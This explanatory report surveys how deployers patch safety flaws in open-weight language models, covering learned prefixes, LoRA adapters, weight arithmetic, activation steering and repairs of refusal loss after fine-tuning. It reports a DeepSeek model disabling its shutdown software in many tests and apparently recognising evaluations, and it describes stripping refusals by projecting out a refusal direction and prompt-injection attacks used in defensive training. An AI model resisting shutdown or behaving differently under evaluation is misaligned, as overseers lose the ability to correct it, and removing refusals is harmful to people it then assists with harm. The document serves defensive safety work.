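# Patching open-weight models downstream: safety adapters, re-alignment, weight arithmetic and activation steering

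## What can a self-hosting deployer change that an API customer cannot?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, known as weights, anyone can download, run and change. Its upstream developer is the organisation that trained and released it. A self-hosting deployer runs the weights on machines it controls, whereas an API customer sends text to a model on the developer's machines and gets text back. If a self-hosting deployer learns of a safety flaw and the developer has not released a corrected model, known as an upstream fix, the deployer can stop using the model, put controls around it, or patch it. A deployer patch changes the model's weights, learned inputs or activations to correct the unsafe behaviour.

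In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a safety-testing group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations on V4.1 Flash-1017, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that when the model was warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the software intended to shut it down in 39% of tests. DeepSeek offers the model's weights for download on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence. Until DeepSeek corrects the behaviour, any organisation running those weights has to deal with it alone.

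Self-hosting deployers and API customers can both add a wrapper, a control such as a filter or a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that doesn't edit the weights or activations. Wrappers can have a large effect. When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, the 39% fell to 2%.

Some companies let API customers change the model itself by uploading training examples to fine-tune a private copy, but the company keeps the weights and can withdraw the option. OpenAI lists self-serve fine-tuning as restricted from January 6, 2027. A post on its developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes the company's notice that active customers can start training jobs until that date, and that models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model.

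In return, API customers get one large benefit, since the developer can repair the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Its *gpt oss model card* states that after release the company can neither add mitigations nor revoke access, and that some deployers will need extra safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's API.

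### Weights, activations and refusal training

Weights are the numbers set during training, mostly arranged in large matrices, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular prompt. A deployer can save edited weights as a new model file, but has to reapply any edit to the activations each time the model runs.

Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text in small units called tokens through a stack of layers. Each token starts as an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers. Every layer then makes two contributions: an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP transforms each token's numbers separately. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) writes the step from layer l to the next as

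x(l+1) = x(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where x is the token's current vector, a the attention contribution and m the MLP contribution. This running sum is the residual stream. Since the layers work by addition, an engineer can add a further vector at any layer, and the later layers will process it along with everything else. After the last layer the model converts the sum into a probability for each possible next token, as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) sets out.

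A developer first trains a base model to predict text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, then turns it into an instruct model that follows requests and holds a conversation. Refusal training usually happens at this stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer rewards the model for answers like those people rated highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, making the better one more probable relative to the worse.

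The resulting refusals can be fragile. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, cite evidence that safe behaviour depends on a small subspace of the weights, which ordinary fine-tuning overwrites. If so, a small, targeted edit might restore safe behaviour. They also cite work that found no clean linear separation between safety and capability. If that is right, such an edit risks damaging other abilities.

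### Where a deployer can intervene

The change furthest from the model's interior is a learned input prefix. It sits in front of the user's text, as a system prompt does, but consists of trained vectors that need not correspond to any words. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) used 50 such vectors. In Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the prefix has 204,800, equal to 0.003% of the model's parameter count. Training adjusts only the prefix and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It first teaches the model to imitate a safer reference model's answers, then to prefer those answers to its own. Customers cannot insert these vectors through an ordinary text API.

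An adapter goes further in. The usual kind is the LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Training leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then runs with

W' = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 trained numbers, 1/128 as many as in W. The rank limits how many independent directions the change to W can have. Hu and colleagues set B to zero at the start, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

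Small adapters take little storage and are easy to undo. Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank-4 adapters on only two of the attention matrices in each layer. A deployer can keep the adapter's update BA separate and apply it only to some requests, or add it to the model's weights W so that the model runs at its original speed. Subtracting BA later recovers the original weights. Hu and colleagues preferred these adapters to trained prefixes, which they found hard to optimise and which take up part of the model's input length.

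A deployer can also change the full weights. One way is to continue training all of them, which on GPT-3 took 1.2 TB of memory against 350 GB with LoRA. The other way is arithmetic. Subtracting the weights of a less safe version of a model from those of a safer version gives a safety vector, and the deployer adds a scaled copy of it to the model that needs repair:

θ(patched) = θ + α × (θ(safer) − θ(less safe))

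Here θ is all the model's weights and α sets the strength. The calculation involves no training, and Seth and colleagues report that it takes seconds.

Activation steering changes the residual stream while the model is generating text. In the common recipe, described in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers run two sets of prompts through the model, one that it should refuse and one that is harmless, and record the residual stream at a fixed token position. The difference between the two sets' average activations, scaled to unit length, is a refusal direction r. Adding it during generation, x' = x + αr, pushes the model towards refusing, and projecting it out, x' = x − (x·r)r, pushes the model away from refusing. In a demonstration by Seth and colleagues, a small Qwen model refused all four harmful prompts before the direction was projected out and none afterwards.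 The access that lets a deployer repair a model's refusals therefore also makes it easy to remove them.

The methods differ in what they require of the deployer:

| Place of the change | Access needed | Reference model or data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned input prefix | Ability to train through the frozen model and to feed it vectors instead of text | Prompts, with text answers from a safer model of any family | A small file of vectors |
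| LoRA adapter | The weights and enough memory to train the adapter | Prompts with safe answers, or pairs of better and worse answers | A removable file, or merged weights |
| Full weights, by training | The weights and much more memory | The same kinds of data, or sets of outputs to forget and to retain | A new model file |
| Full weights, by arithmetic | The weights, with no training run | A safer and a less safe version with matching architecture | A new model file |
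| Activations at run time | Serving software that can alter the residual stream | Typically a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones | An edit that lasts only while the software applies it |

Seth and colleagues observe that when a deployer can't use a method, it is usually because they can't supply something it requires. For example, the DeepSeek model's weights are available, but a safety vector also requires a version of the model that reliably accepts shutdown. Earlier V4 models are the obvious candidates, but Fangcun found that they did worse on several safety tests, including one with explicit instructions to allow shutdown.

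### Safety drift and inherited flaws

Whether a safer version exists depends largely on where the flaw came from. Safety drift occurs when later fine-tuning causes a model to lose safe behaviour it had at release. This can happen even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned instruct models on material such as mathematics, code and medical text, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused fewer harmful requests than the originals. An inherited flaw, by contrast, was already in the model when the upstream developer released it.

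A deployer whose own fine-tuning caused the drift still has the released model as a reference for safe behavior. It also has its training data, so it can repeat the fine-tuning with a safeguard added. A deployer that downloaded someone else's derivative (a model made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing a released one) may have neither advantage. Seth and colleagues' guidance on choosing a repair comes entirely from drift they induced themselves, and they leave open whether it applies to a third party's model with unknown drift and no training records.

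Restoring the released model's behaviour can't fix a flaw that was already in that model, so the deployer has to get safe behaviour from somewhere else. Arif and colleagues designed their prefix for this case, to cover known gaps until the next major release. They say major releases typically come once or twice a year. They imagine the vendor making the patch and sending it to customers, but the method needs only the flawed model and text from a safer one, so a self-hosting deployer with a suitable safer model to copy could also make the patch.

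Weight arithmetic may also be possible, because a deployer could train the safer version of the model that it requires. Seth and colleagues did this for their safety vector, using DPO on a public dataset of human preferences. The repair would then depend on the deployer's training run and on how well the preference data covered the flaw. Most of the published methods were built and tested for drift, and their good results on drift are weak evidence that they would fix inherited flaws.

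The two problems can also occur in the same model. In one case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions and then gave it adversarial prompts about fair lending. The tuned model refused none of them, and 96% of its responses leaked justifications based on protected attributes such as sex or religion. The model had already performed poorly before tuning, when it refused only 8.3% of the prompts and leaked such justifications in 67% of responses. The best combination of repairs brought refusals back to 8.3%, which undid the drift in refusals, but the model still failed to refuse more than nine in ten of the prompts.

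### Measuring a repair

Researchers usually measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests the model complies with, so a lower rate is safer. Some instead report the refusal rate on harmful requests, which is roughly the reverse. The two rates do not always add up to 100%, because a model can also give a useless answer. In tests by Seth and colleagues, one medical model answered a question about stealing controlled drugs by repeating a stock sentence about regulations.

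Both figures depend heavily on the choice of test. Seth and colleagues gave the same medically tuned Llama model two standard sets of harmful requests, and it refused 80% of those in HarmBench and 22% of those in AdvBench. They therefore average results across seven benchmarks, but warn that a good average doesn't guarantee a model is safe.

A model that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero but no practical use. Researchers therefore measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, often using prompts that sound alarming but are benign. They also run capability tests, such as school mathematics problems or medical exam questions, before and after the repair. In the comparison by Seth and colleagues, the SCRUB method reduced a model's score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K to zero, which a safety test alone would have missed.

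These measures suit flaws that refusal can fix, but many flaws need other tests. To test for toxic language, Arif and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each prompt and scored their toxicity. A deployer of the DeepSeek model would need to repeat something like Fangcun's shutdown tests, since a model can refuse every harmful request and still disable the software meant to stop it. AsiaOne reports Fangcun's warning that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, so even those tests may not show how it behaves in normal use.

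## How is an adapter trained to correct a flaw the released model always had?

To correct a flaw inherited from the released model, a deployer first collects prompts on which the model fails. The deployer then gets a better answer to each prompt, usually from a second, safer model called the teacher, and trains the adapter to reproduce those answers. Often the deployer trains the adapter again on pairs of better and worse answers.

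Arif and colleagues, of IBM Research and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, call their version of this procedure "safety policy patching". Their patch, P, consists of 50 learned vectors prepended to the model's input.

### Collecting prompts and better answers

To reduce toxic language, Arif and colleagues used sentence openings known to draw toxic continuations, taken from the public collection RealToxicityPrompts. They trained on 1,079 of these prompts and kept 120 for testing. The teacher was a public version of the same model that other researchers had already made less toxic.

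For each prompt they generated 25 continuations from the flawed model and 25 from the teacher, and scored them all for toxicity from 0 to 1 with an automated rater, the Perspective API. The teacher's least toxic continuation became the preferred answer, y(w), and a continuation from the flawed model became the rejected answer, y(l). With S as the toxicity score, they kept a pair only if it passed two filters:

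S(y(w)) ≤ 0.5

|S(y(l)) − S(y(w))| > 0.3

The first filter removes pairs in which even the preferred answer is toxic. Training on such pairs would teach the model to choose mildly toxic answers over severely toxic ones, when it should avoid both. The second filter removes pairs whose answers are too similar to provide a clear training signal.

Other flaws need a different judge. For gender bias, Arif and colleagues scored answers with a formula combining two bias measures. For harmful requests, they used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and kept a pair only if the classifier rated the teacher's answer safe and the flawed model's answer unsafe. A deployer therefore needs an automatic judge of the flaw as well as a teacher, and the judge's mistakes will end up in the training data.

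### Why the training has two stages

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The teacher writes one answer y* to each prompt x, always choosing its most probable next token, and training adjusts the prefix to minimise

L(P) = −Σ log π(y*(t) | [P; x], y*(<t))

Here π is the probability that the flawed model assigns to token t of the teacher's answer, given the prefix, the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The sum runs over every token of every answer. The loss falls as the flawed model assigns higher probability to the teacher's tokens.

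Before training, Arif and colleagues set the vectors to the embeddings of a short written instruction to generate safe responses. On Llama-2-7B, 82% of test prompts drew no toxic continuation after training from this start, compared with 34% after a random start.

The second stage is DPO, which minimises the average over all pairs of

L(P) = −log σ(β × r)

r = log[π(y(w) | P, x) / π(y(w) | x)] − log[π(y(l) | P, x) / π(y(l) | x)]

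The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity r measures how far the prefix has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A prefix with no effect has r = 0 and a loss of 0.693. If the prefix doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, r is about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the value Arif and colleagues used, the loss then falls to 0.626.

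They also tried each stage alone. Supervised training kept the text fluent but left toxicity close to its original level. After that stage, the model favoured the better answer in only about half of the pairs, no better than chance. DPO alone reduced toxicity but damaged the writing and sharply raised perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and a sharp rise often means the text has become garbled. Supervised training followed by DPO reduced toxicity and kept perplexity near the teacher's.

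### What the prefixes achieved

Arif and colleagues compared each patched model with the original, with its teacher, and with the original given a one-line written instruction to be safe or unbiased.

| Flaw and measure | Model | Original | With instruction | With prefix | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
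| | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| | Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gender bias: sentences with gendered words | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| | Vicuna-7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests: attack success rate | Gemma2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

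The toxicity results are the best evidence that a prefix can correct an inherited flaw, because the models had the flaw at release. The prefixes also lowered the toxic rate on ATTAQ, a set of adversarial prompts from a different source, from 84.2% to 5.8% for Llama-2-7B and from 80.8% to 17.5% for Llama-3-8B. The effect on general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the two Llama models lost less than one percentage point, while Aya-23-8B fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

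The gender-bias results are weaker than they look in the table. Arif and colleagues also measured how unevenly each model splits its next-word probability between female and male words, where 0 means an even split. Vicuna-13B's score barely moved, from 0.45 to 0.43, although the gendered words had disappeared from its text. The teacher scored 0.14. The sample outputs also suggest that the patched Vicuna-7B gives stock answers that ignore the prompt. Given one prompt about a friend who likes gray and another about a friend who likes collecting, it continued both with nearly the same sentences about a sociable person who enjoys travel. Such answers contain no gendered words and still have good perplexity.

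The zeros for harmful requests are even weaker evidence. Arif and colleagues made the vulnerable models themselves by fine-tuning on harmless instructions until the models complied more readily, so the patch repaired safety drift rather than an inherited flaw. They report no test for over-refusal, which could account for the zeros. Oddly, each patched model also has the same perplexity as its teacher to four decimal places, even though the answers were sampled at random and the published examples differ in wording.

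Correcting several flaws at once was difficult. When Arif and colleagues averaged a toxicity prefix and a bias prefix for Llama-2-7B, every test prompt again drew a toxic continuation. They did better by training one prefix on toxicity and then on bias, with toxicity examples mixed into the second round, but the share of prompts that drew a toxic continuation still rose from 43% after the first round to 58% after the second. After a third round of training, on harmful requests, it reached 85%. The true size of the effect on Llama-2-7B is uncertain, because the main test gave 12.5% rather than 43% for a toxicity prefix on the same model, with the same number of prompts and continuations.

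### Prefix or LoRA adapter?

Arif and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same toxicity data in the same two stages. They took the highest toxicity score among each prompt's continuations, then averaged those scores across the prompts.

| Patch for Llama-2-7B | Trained numbers | Average maximum toxicity | Training time | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, 50 vectors | 0.2 million | 0.24 | 1.70 hours | 2.5% |
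| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 0.24 | 2.00 hours | 22.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 0.21 | 2.32 hours | 24% |

The unpatched model scored about 0.78, so all three removed most of the toxicity. The larger adapter did slightly better than the prefix, and LoRA still did better when both methods were trained on only 20% or 50% of the data. Merging the LoRA adapter into the model's weights eliminates its extra running time. Lengthening the prefix to 100 vectors lowered the score to about 0.14, but used more memory and made the input longer.

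### When the deployer makes the patch

A small patch is useful when a vendor sends it to customers, as Arif and colleagues imagine. Their patch is 4.71 MB, compared with 13 GB for the full Llama-2-7B model, so a customer on an ordinary connection could download it in under a second instead of 19 minutes. A deployer that trains its own patch has less reason to care about size and might choose the more effective LoRA adapter.

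A deployer can also run the training, which takes about 1.7 GPU-hours. Failure examples and a teacher model are harder to get. A vendor can collect failures from all its customers and may have a safer model in-house to use as the teacher, while a deployer sees only its own traffic and has to find a teacher elsewhere.

A different model can be a better teacher than a safer version of the flawed model. In a test with fewer continuations per prompt, Llama-2-7B had a toxic rate of 18.3% after learning from a detoxified Llama-2, 8.3% after learning from a detoxified Aya-23, and 5.0% after learning from a detoxified Llama-3.

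Arif and colleagues give three reasons to use a safer model as a teacher for a patch instead of running it directly: the teacher may be available only through an API, one teacher can supply patches for many different models, and some devices lack the bandwidth or storage for a full replacement. These reasons are sound but don't always apply. In their harmful-request experiment, the teacher was a version of the same model with extra training on refusals, so a deployer able to make that version could have used it directly.

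### Meta's adapters against prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters to correct this flaw in several released models.

The unpatched model wrote both answers in every training pair, so no safer teacher was needed. Each pair started from an ordinary instruction that came with some data, such as a request for a recipe with the word "omelette" as the data. A second instruction, such as a question about the origins of yoga, was then inserted into the data. The preferred answer was the model's response to the recipe request without the insertion, and the rejected answer was its response to the yoga question alone.

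Chen and colleagues made 19,157 pairs this way and trained with DPO alone. Training the rank-32 adapter for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct took seven hours on eight H200 GPUs, and training one for an 8-billion-parameter Llama took less than half an hour on eight H100s.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether training answers written by a stronger model would work better, but they worked worse. The patched 70B model still followed 28.5% of the injections in InjecAgent, a test of models that use software tools, when it was trained on answers from GPT-5, compared with 0.5% when it was trained on answers from the unpatched Llama. They attribute the difference to style: if the preferred answers are in the model's own style, training can focus on which instructions to obey, whereas GPT-5's answers also push the model to imitate GPT-5's style.

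The placement of injected instructions in the training examples also mattered. An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, put every injected instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that this taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it came from the user. When asked to read a file and adjust a rent payment, the model returned an empty answer. It completed 15.5% of the simulated office and personal tasks in AgentDojo. When the researchers moved about half of the injections to the start of the data, it completed 84.5%.

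The table gives results before and after the patch. SEP tests a wide range of injected instructions and counts an attack as successful if any of six versions works.

| Model | SEP attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.7% → 4.0% | 14.7% → 1.9% | 59.8% → 84.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 96.2% → 5.4% | 4.9% → 1.2% | 56.7% → 54.6% |
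| Qwen3.6-27B | 98.9% → 6.4% | 26.7% → 2.2% | 89.7% → 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.3% → 5.8% | 3.4% → 0.7% | 43.3% → 42.3% |

Only Llama-3.3-70B showed a jump in completed tasks; the other three models lost one or two points. Before the patch, Llama often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in a loop, and Chen and colleagues don't know why the training fixed this.

Meta developed the Llama models, so the repair of those models came from their own developer. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the two Qwen rows more closely match a self-hosting deployer's position. The repair worked about as well on them, although Chen and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3.6-27B only with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

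A deployer can also use the finished adapter. The model card, *Meta-SecAlign-70B*, offers it for commercial use to organisations that request access, and gives code for loading it alongside the original Llama weights. The deployer then has to change its application to put untrusted text in a separate "input" role, because the adapter protects only against instructions placed there. The deployer can also weaken the adapter without retraining it, by reducing the factor that multiplies BA. Chen and colleagues found that a weaker setting let more attacks through and changed general performance very little. They warn that even at full strength the adapter doesn't stop attackers who optimise their injections against it, and that it isn't meant to stop users who make harmful requests themselves.

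Training a model on its own behavior in this way probably works only if the model already behaves well in some other context. The DeepSeek model in Fangcun's shutdown tests may meet this condition, because it nearly always allowed shutdown when the prompt explicitly told it to. A deployer could record how the model behaves with that instruction and train it to behave the same way when the instruction is absent. This would be a new use of the method, however, and its success against prompt injection doesn't guarantee that it would work for shutdown.

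### Two repairs of DeepSeek R1

When it was released, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, evaded questions on topics that are censored in China and complied with many harmful requests. A repair therefore had to make it refuse less on the censored topics and more on harmful requests.

The search company Perplexity released *R1 1776*, an early attempt to remove censorship from DeepSeek R1. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, built a multilingual classifier to recognise them, and used it to collect 40,000 user prompts. It then trained the model on factual answers. The classifier is the useful part for a deployer, because it turned a general complaint about the model into a large set of prompts that the model handled badly.

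Microsoft then trained its own version of R1, *MAI-DS-R1*, on about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public dataset. Microsoft used R1 to generate the reasoning and answers for both sets. It tested the result on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages and on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Measure | DeepSeek R1 | Perplexity's version | Microsoft's version |
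|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-topic prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| How well the answers addressed the question, 0 to 4 | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Attack success rate, final answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| MMLU | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

Perplexity's repair worked as intended, but in Microsoft's tests the patched model was slightly more likely to help with harmful requests and noticeably worse at mathematics in Chinese. Microsoft's version avoided both side effects, probably in part because its training data covered safety as well as censorship. Microsoft had an interest in the outcome of this comparison and scored answer quality with an internal metric.

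The repair for harmful requests was also incomplete. About one request in five still succeeded, and for cybercrime the success rate fell only from 51.9% to 38.5%. Microsoft advises users to keep content filters and monitoring in place. The project was much larger than training a 50-vector prefix. It used some 460,000 training examples and produced a complete 671-billion-parameter model, which a deployer must install in place of the original.

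### NVIDIA's recipe for open models

NVIDIA published *Safety for Agentic AI*, a general procedure that a company could apply to an open-weight model of its choice. The procedure tests the model for unsafe content and security weaknesses, fine-tunes it on a blend of four datasets, and tests it again. It calls for eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. As in the Meta and Microsoft cases, the training answers come from the target model or a closely related model.

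NVIDIA reports that the model's content-safety score rose from 88% to 94%, so failures fell by half. Its security score, the share of attack types on which the model does better than average, rose from 56% to 63%. NVIDIA says it measured no loss of accuracy, but it identifies the model only as an open-weight baseline, which makes these results hard to compare with the others.

NVIDIA stopped maintaining the recipe on April 22, 2026, so a deployer that adopted it would now have to maintain it alone. NVIDIA points users to separate tools for scanning models, filtering their inputs and outputs, and generating training data.

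## Can a little further training restore safety lost in fine-tuning?

When a deployer's fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, a few minutes of further training on a handful of examples can often restore most of them. So little training can be enough because fine-tuning seems to disconnect refusal more than erase it. It is less clear that the repaired model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as the original did, because most experiments tested only whether it refused.

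### Refusal survives the damage

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The model's attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a list of 330 harmful requests, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Two versions that had extra refusal training beforehand started at 0% but still rose to 59.6% and 85.7%.

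To find out what had happened inside the model, they converted its activations after each layer into scores for the next word, then compared the highest-scoring refusal word with the highest-scoring compliance word. In the damaged model, the refusal score still climbed through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score climbed earlier and ended higher. So the model still computed a refusal signal, but a stronger compliance signal outweighed it.

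A simpler test supports the same conclusion. When Guo and colleagues made every answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one damaged Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other, with no change to the weights. Those opening words can't have taught the model anything about harm. But they would probably make it refuse many harmless requests too, so the test is better evidence that the model can still refuse than that it can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

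Guo and colleagues place the damage in the last layers. Their best evidence is that the sensitivity of refusals to small weight changes in part of the last layer's MLP rose 11-fold after the fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They also found that replacing the last layer's output in the damaged model with the undamaged model's output restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost no computation follows the last layer, so copying its output would carry over the undamaged model's answer wherever the damage was.

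If a fine-tuned model still has the ability to refuse, a little training should be enough to make it refuse harmful requests again. In both Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on 100 harmless samples, training on 10 safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 samples, 50 safety examples reversed the loss of safety. The same training did little to restore other abilities. Fine-tuning all the weights of one Llama model on 5,000 samples cut its MMLU score from 63.1% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the safety training raised it only to 28.1%.

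A deployer can also limit the damage in advance by fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter. After fine-tuning on 100 samples, the released Llama had an attack success rate of 2.4% with LoRA, compared with 75.4% without it. With LoRA, the rate rose to 44.8% after 5,000 samples.

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, reached a similar conclusion about smaller models trained to reason like DeepSeek R1. They removed the neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for refusing. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, whereas removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. They then trained LoRA adapters on a few layers of the intact model so that its activations on harmful prompts matched those of the copy without the reasoning neurons. A second training goal kept its activations on reasoning problems unchanged.

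That method may suit a deployer that has downloaded someone else's derivative, because it uses the cut-down copy in place of an earlier, safer version. The deployer needs harmful prompts but no safe answers to them. The repair in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* does need the original model, but it involves no training. It only writes the original's refusal direction into the damaged weights.

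### Repair with a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the training set to one example: a question about how to bypass system security checks, with a two-sentence answer that declines and advises the user to follow security guidelines. They trained each damaged model on this example for ten epochs, which took one or two minutes on a GPU for Llama-2-7B.

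They chose the example from 256 candidates. These were harmful requests in 11 categories, each with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. A good example should make the repaired model behave like the original on harmful requests and like the fine-tuned model on its task. Leaving aside a small term that stabilises the search, they looked for the example that minimises

D(original, repaired) on harmful requests + D(fine-tuned, repaired) on task requests

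Here "repaired" means the fine-tuned model after training on the candidate. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ. A deployer could skip this search and reuse the published example, as Zhang and colleagues did for all their models.

The table shows each model's attack success rate before any fine-tuning, and its rates before and after the repair for each of three kinds of fine-tuning data.

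| Model | Before fine-tuning | 100 harmful examples | Dialogue summaries | Database queries and 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% → 0.0% | 30.9% → 0.0% | 96.7% → 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 98.2% → 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% → 10.0% | 33.9% → 10.3% | 99.4% → 10.3% |

The repair changed the models' task scores by at most 0.3 percentage points. It worked about as well after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. It still worked when the harmful data included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer.

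The example's generality mattered more than its wording. Three general refusals lowered the attack success rate of a damaged Llama-2-7B from 95.2% to 0.3% or less. Refusals about one kind of harm were less effective. An example about malware lowered the rate to 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice lowered it to 15.2%.

In all nine cases in the table, the repaired model has a lower attack success rate than it had before fine-tuning. The example therefore restored the refusals that fine-tuning had removed and also made the models refuse requests that they answered before fine-tuning.

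### Why one example can do the work of many

Zhang and colleagues explain their result through the gradient, which specifies how to change each weight so that the desired answer becomes more probable. For each weight matrix, the gradient is a matrix of the same shape. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits it into separate directions of change and gives each a strength σ. The share of the gradient's "energy" in its k strongest directions is

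CER(k) = (σ(1)² + … + σ(k)²) / (sum of σ² over all directions)

A matrix in one of these models has thousands of possible directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest 10 directions account for 85% of the safety gradient's energy, and the strongest 20 account for 92%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest 20 account for 95%.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the gradient of the single example with the average gradient over the whole candidate set. Their directions overlapped by 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.94 for Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 (none shared) to 1 (complete overlap), so one example pushes the weights in nearly the same directions as 256 do. To test this directly, they replaced the training with a single change to the weights along only the strongest directions. Between 20 and 50 directions were enough to restore refusals to about their original level.

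The concentration may have less to do with safety than this account implies. Each token contributes only one direction to a weight matrix's gradient, so a short question and answer can't produce many directions, whatever the subject. Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figures for ordinary examples of the same length.

When Guo and colleagues measured sensitivity to weight changes, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions. This difference may partly arise because refusals all resemble one another, while answers to science questions don't. That similarity would help explain why refusal is easy to teach, but it would not mean that the few strongest directions contain the model's judgement about harm.

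### Why more examples can make the model worse

If one example provides most of the safety improvement, more examples can add little. When Zhang and colleagues used more, attack success barely changed, but accuracy on the database task fell noticeably.

They do not isolate the cause, but another of their experiments suggests one. When they varied the strength of the correction along the safety directions, attack success dropped sharply once the strength passed 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began to refuse ordinary requests and its task performance fell quickly. Extra refusal examples probably overshoot in a similar way. A training set made up only of refusals doesn't reward the model for continuing to do its task, so once the model refuses harmful requests again, further training can only push it away from the task.

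The effect on general ability varies. In most of the models that Guo and colleagues repaired with 50 examples, general test scores held steady or rose slightly, but in two, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 11 and 13 percentage points. Safety recovery can also be incomplete, as *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found in a comparison of six fine-tuning methods.

### TRACE and a second test of the single example

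A deployer with many fine-tuned versions of one model would have to repeat these repairs for each one. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trained one LoRA adapter for each released model and added it unchanged to any version fine-tuned from that model.

Their training alternates between damaging the model and training the adapter to repair it. First, with the adapter switched off, they briefly fine-tune the model on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. Then they freeze the model, switch the adapter on, and train the adapter so that the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones. They repeat both steps many times, so the adapter has to work on an increasingly damaged model. Preparing the adapter for Llama-3.1-8B took 21 minutes, and adding it to a fine-tuned version took 0.4 seconds.

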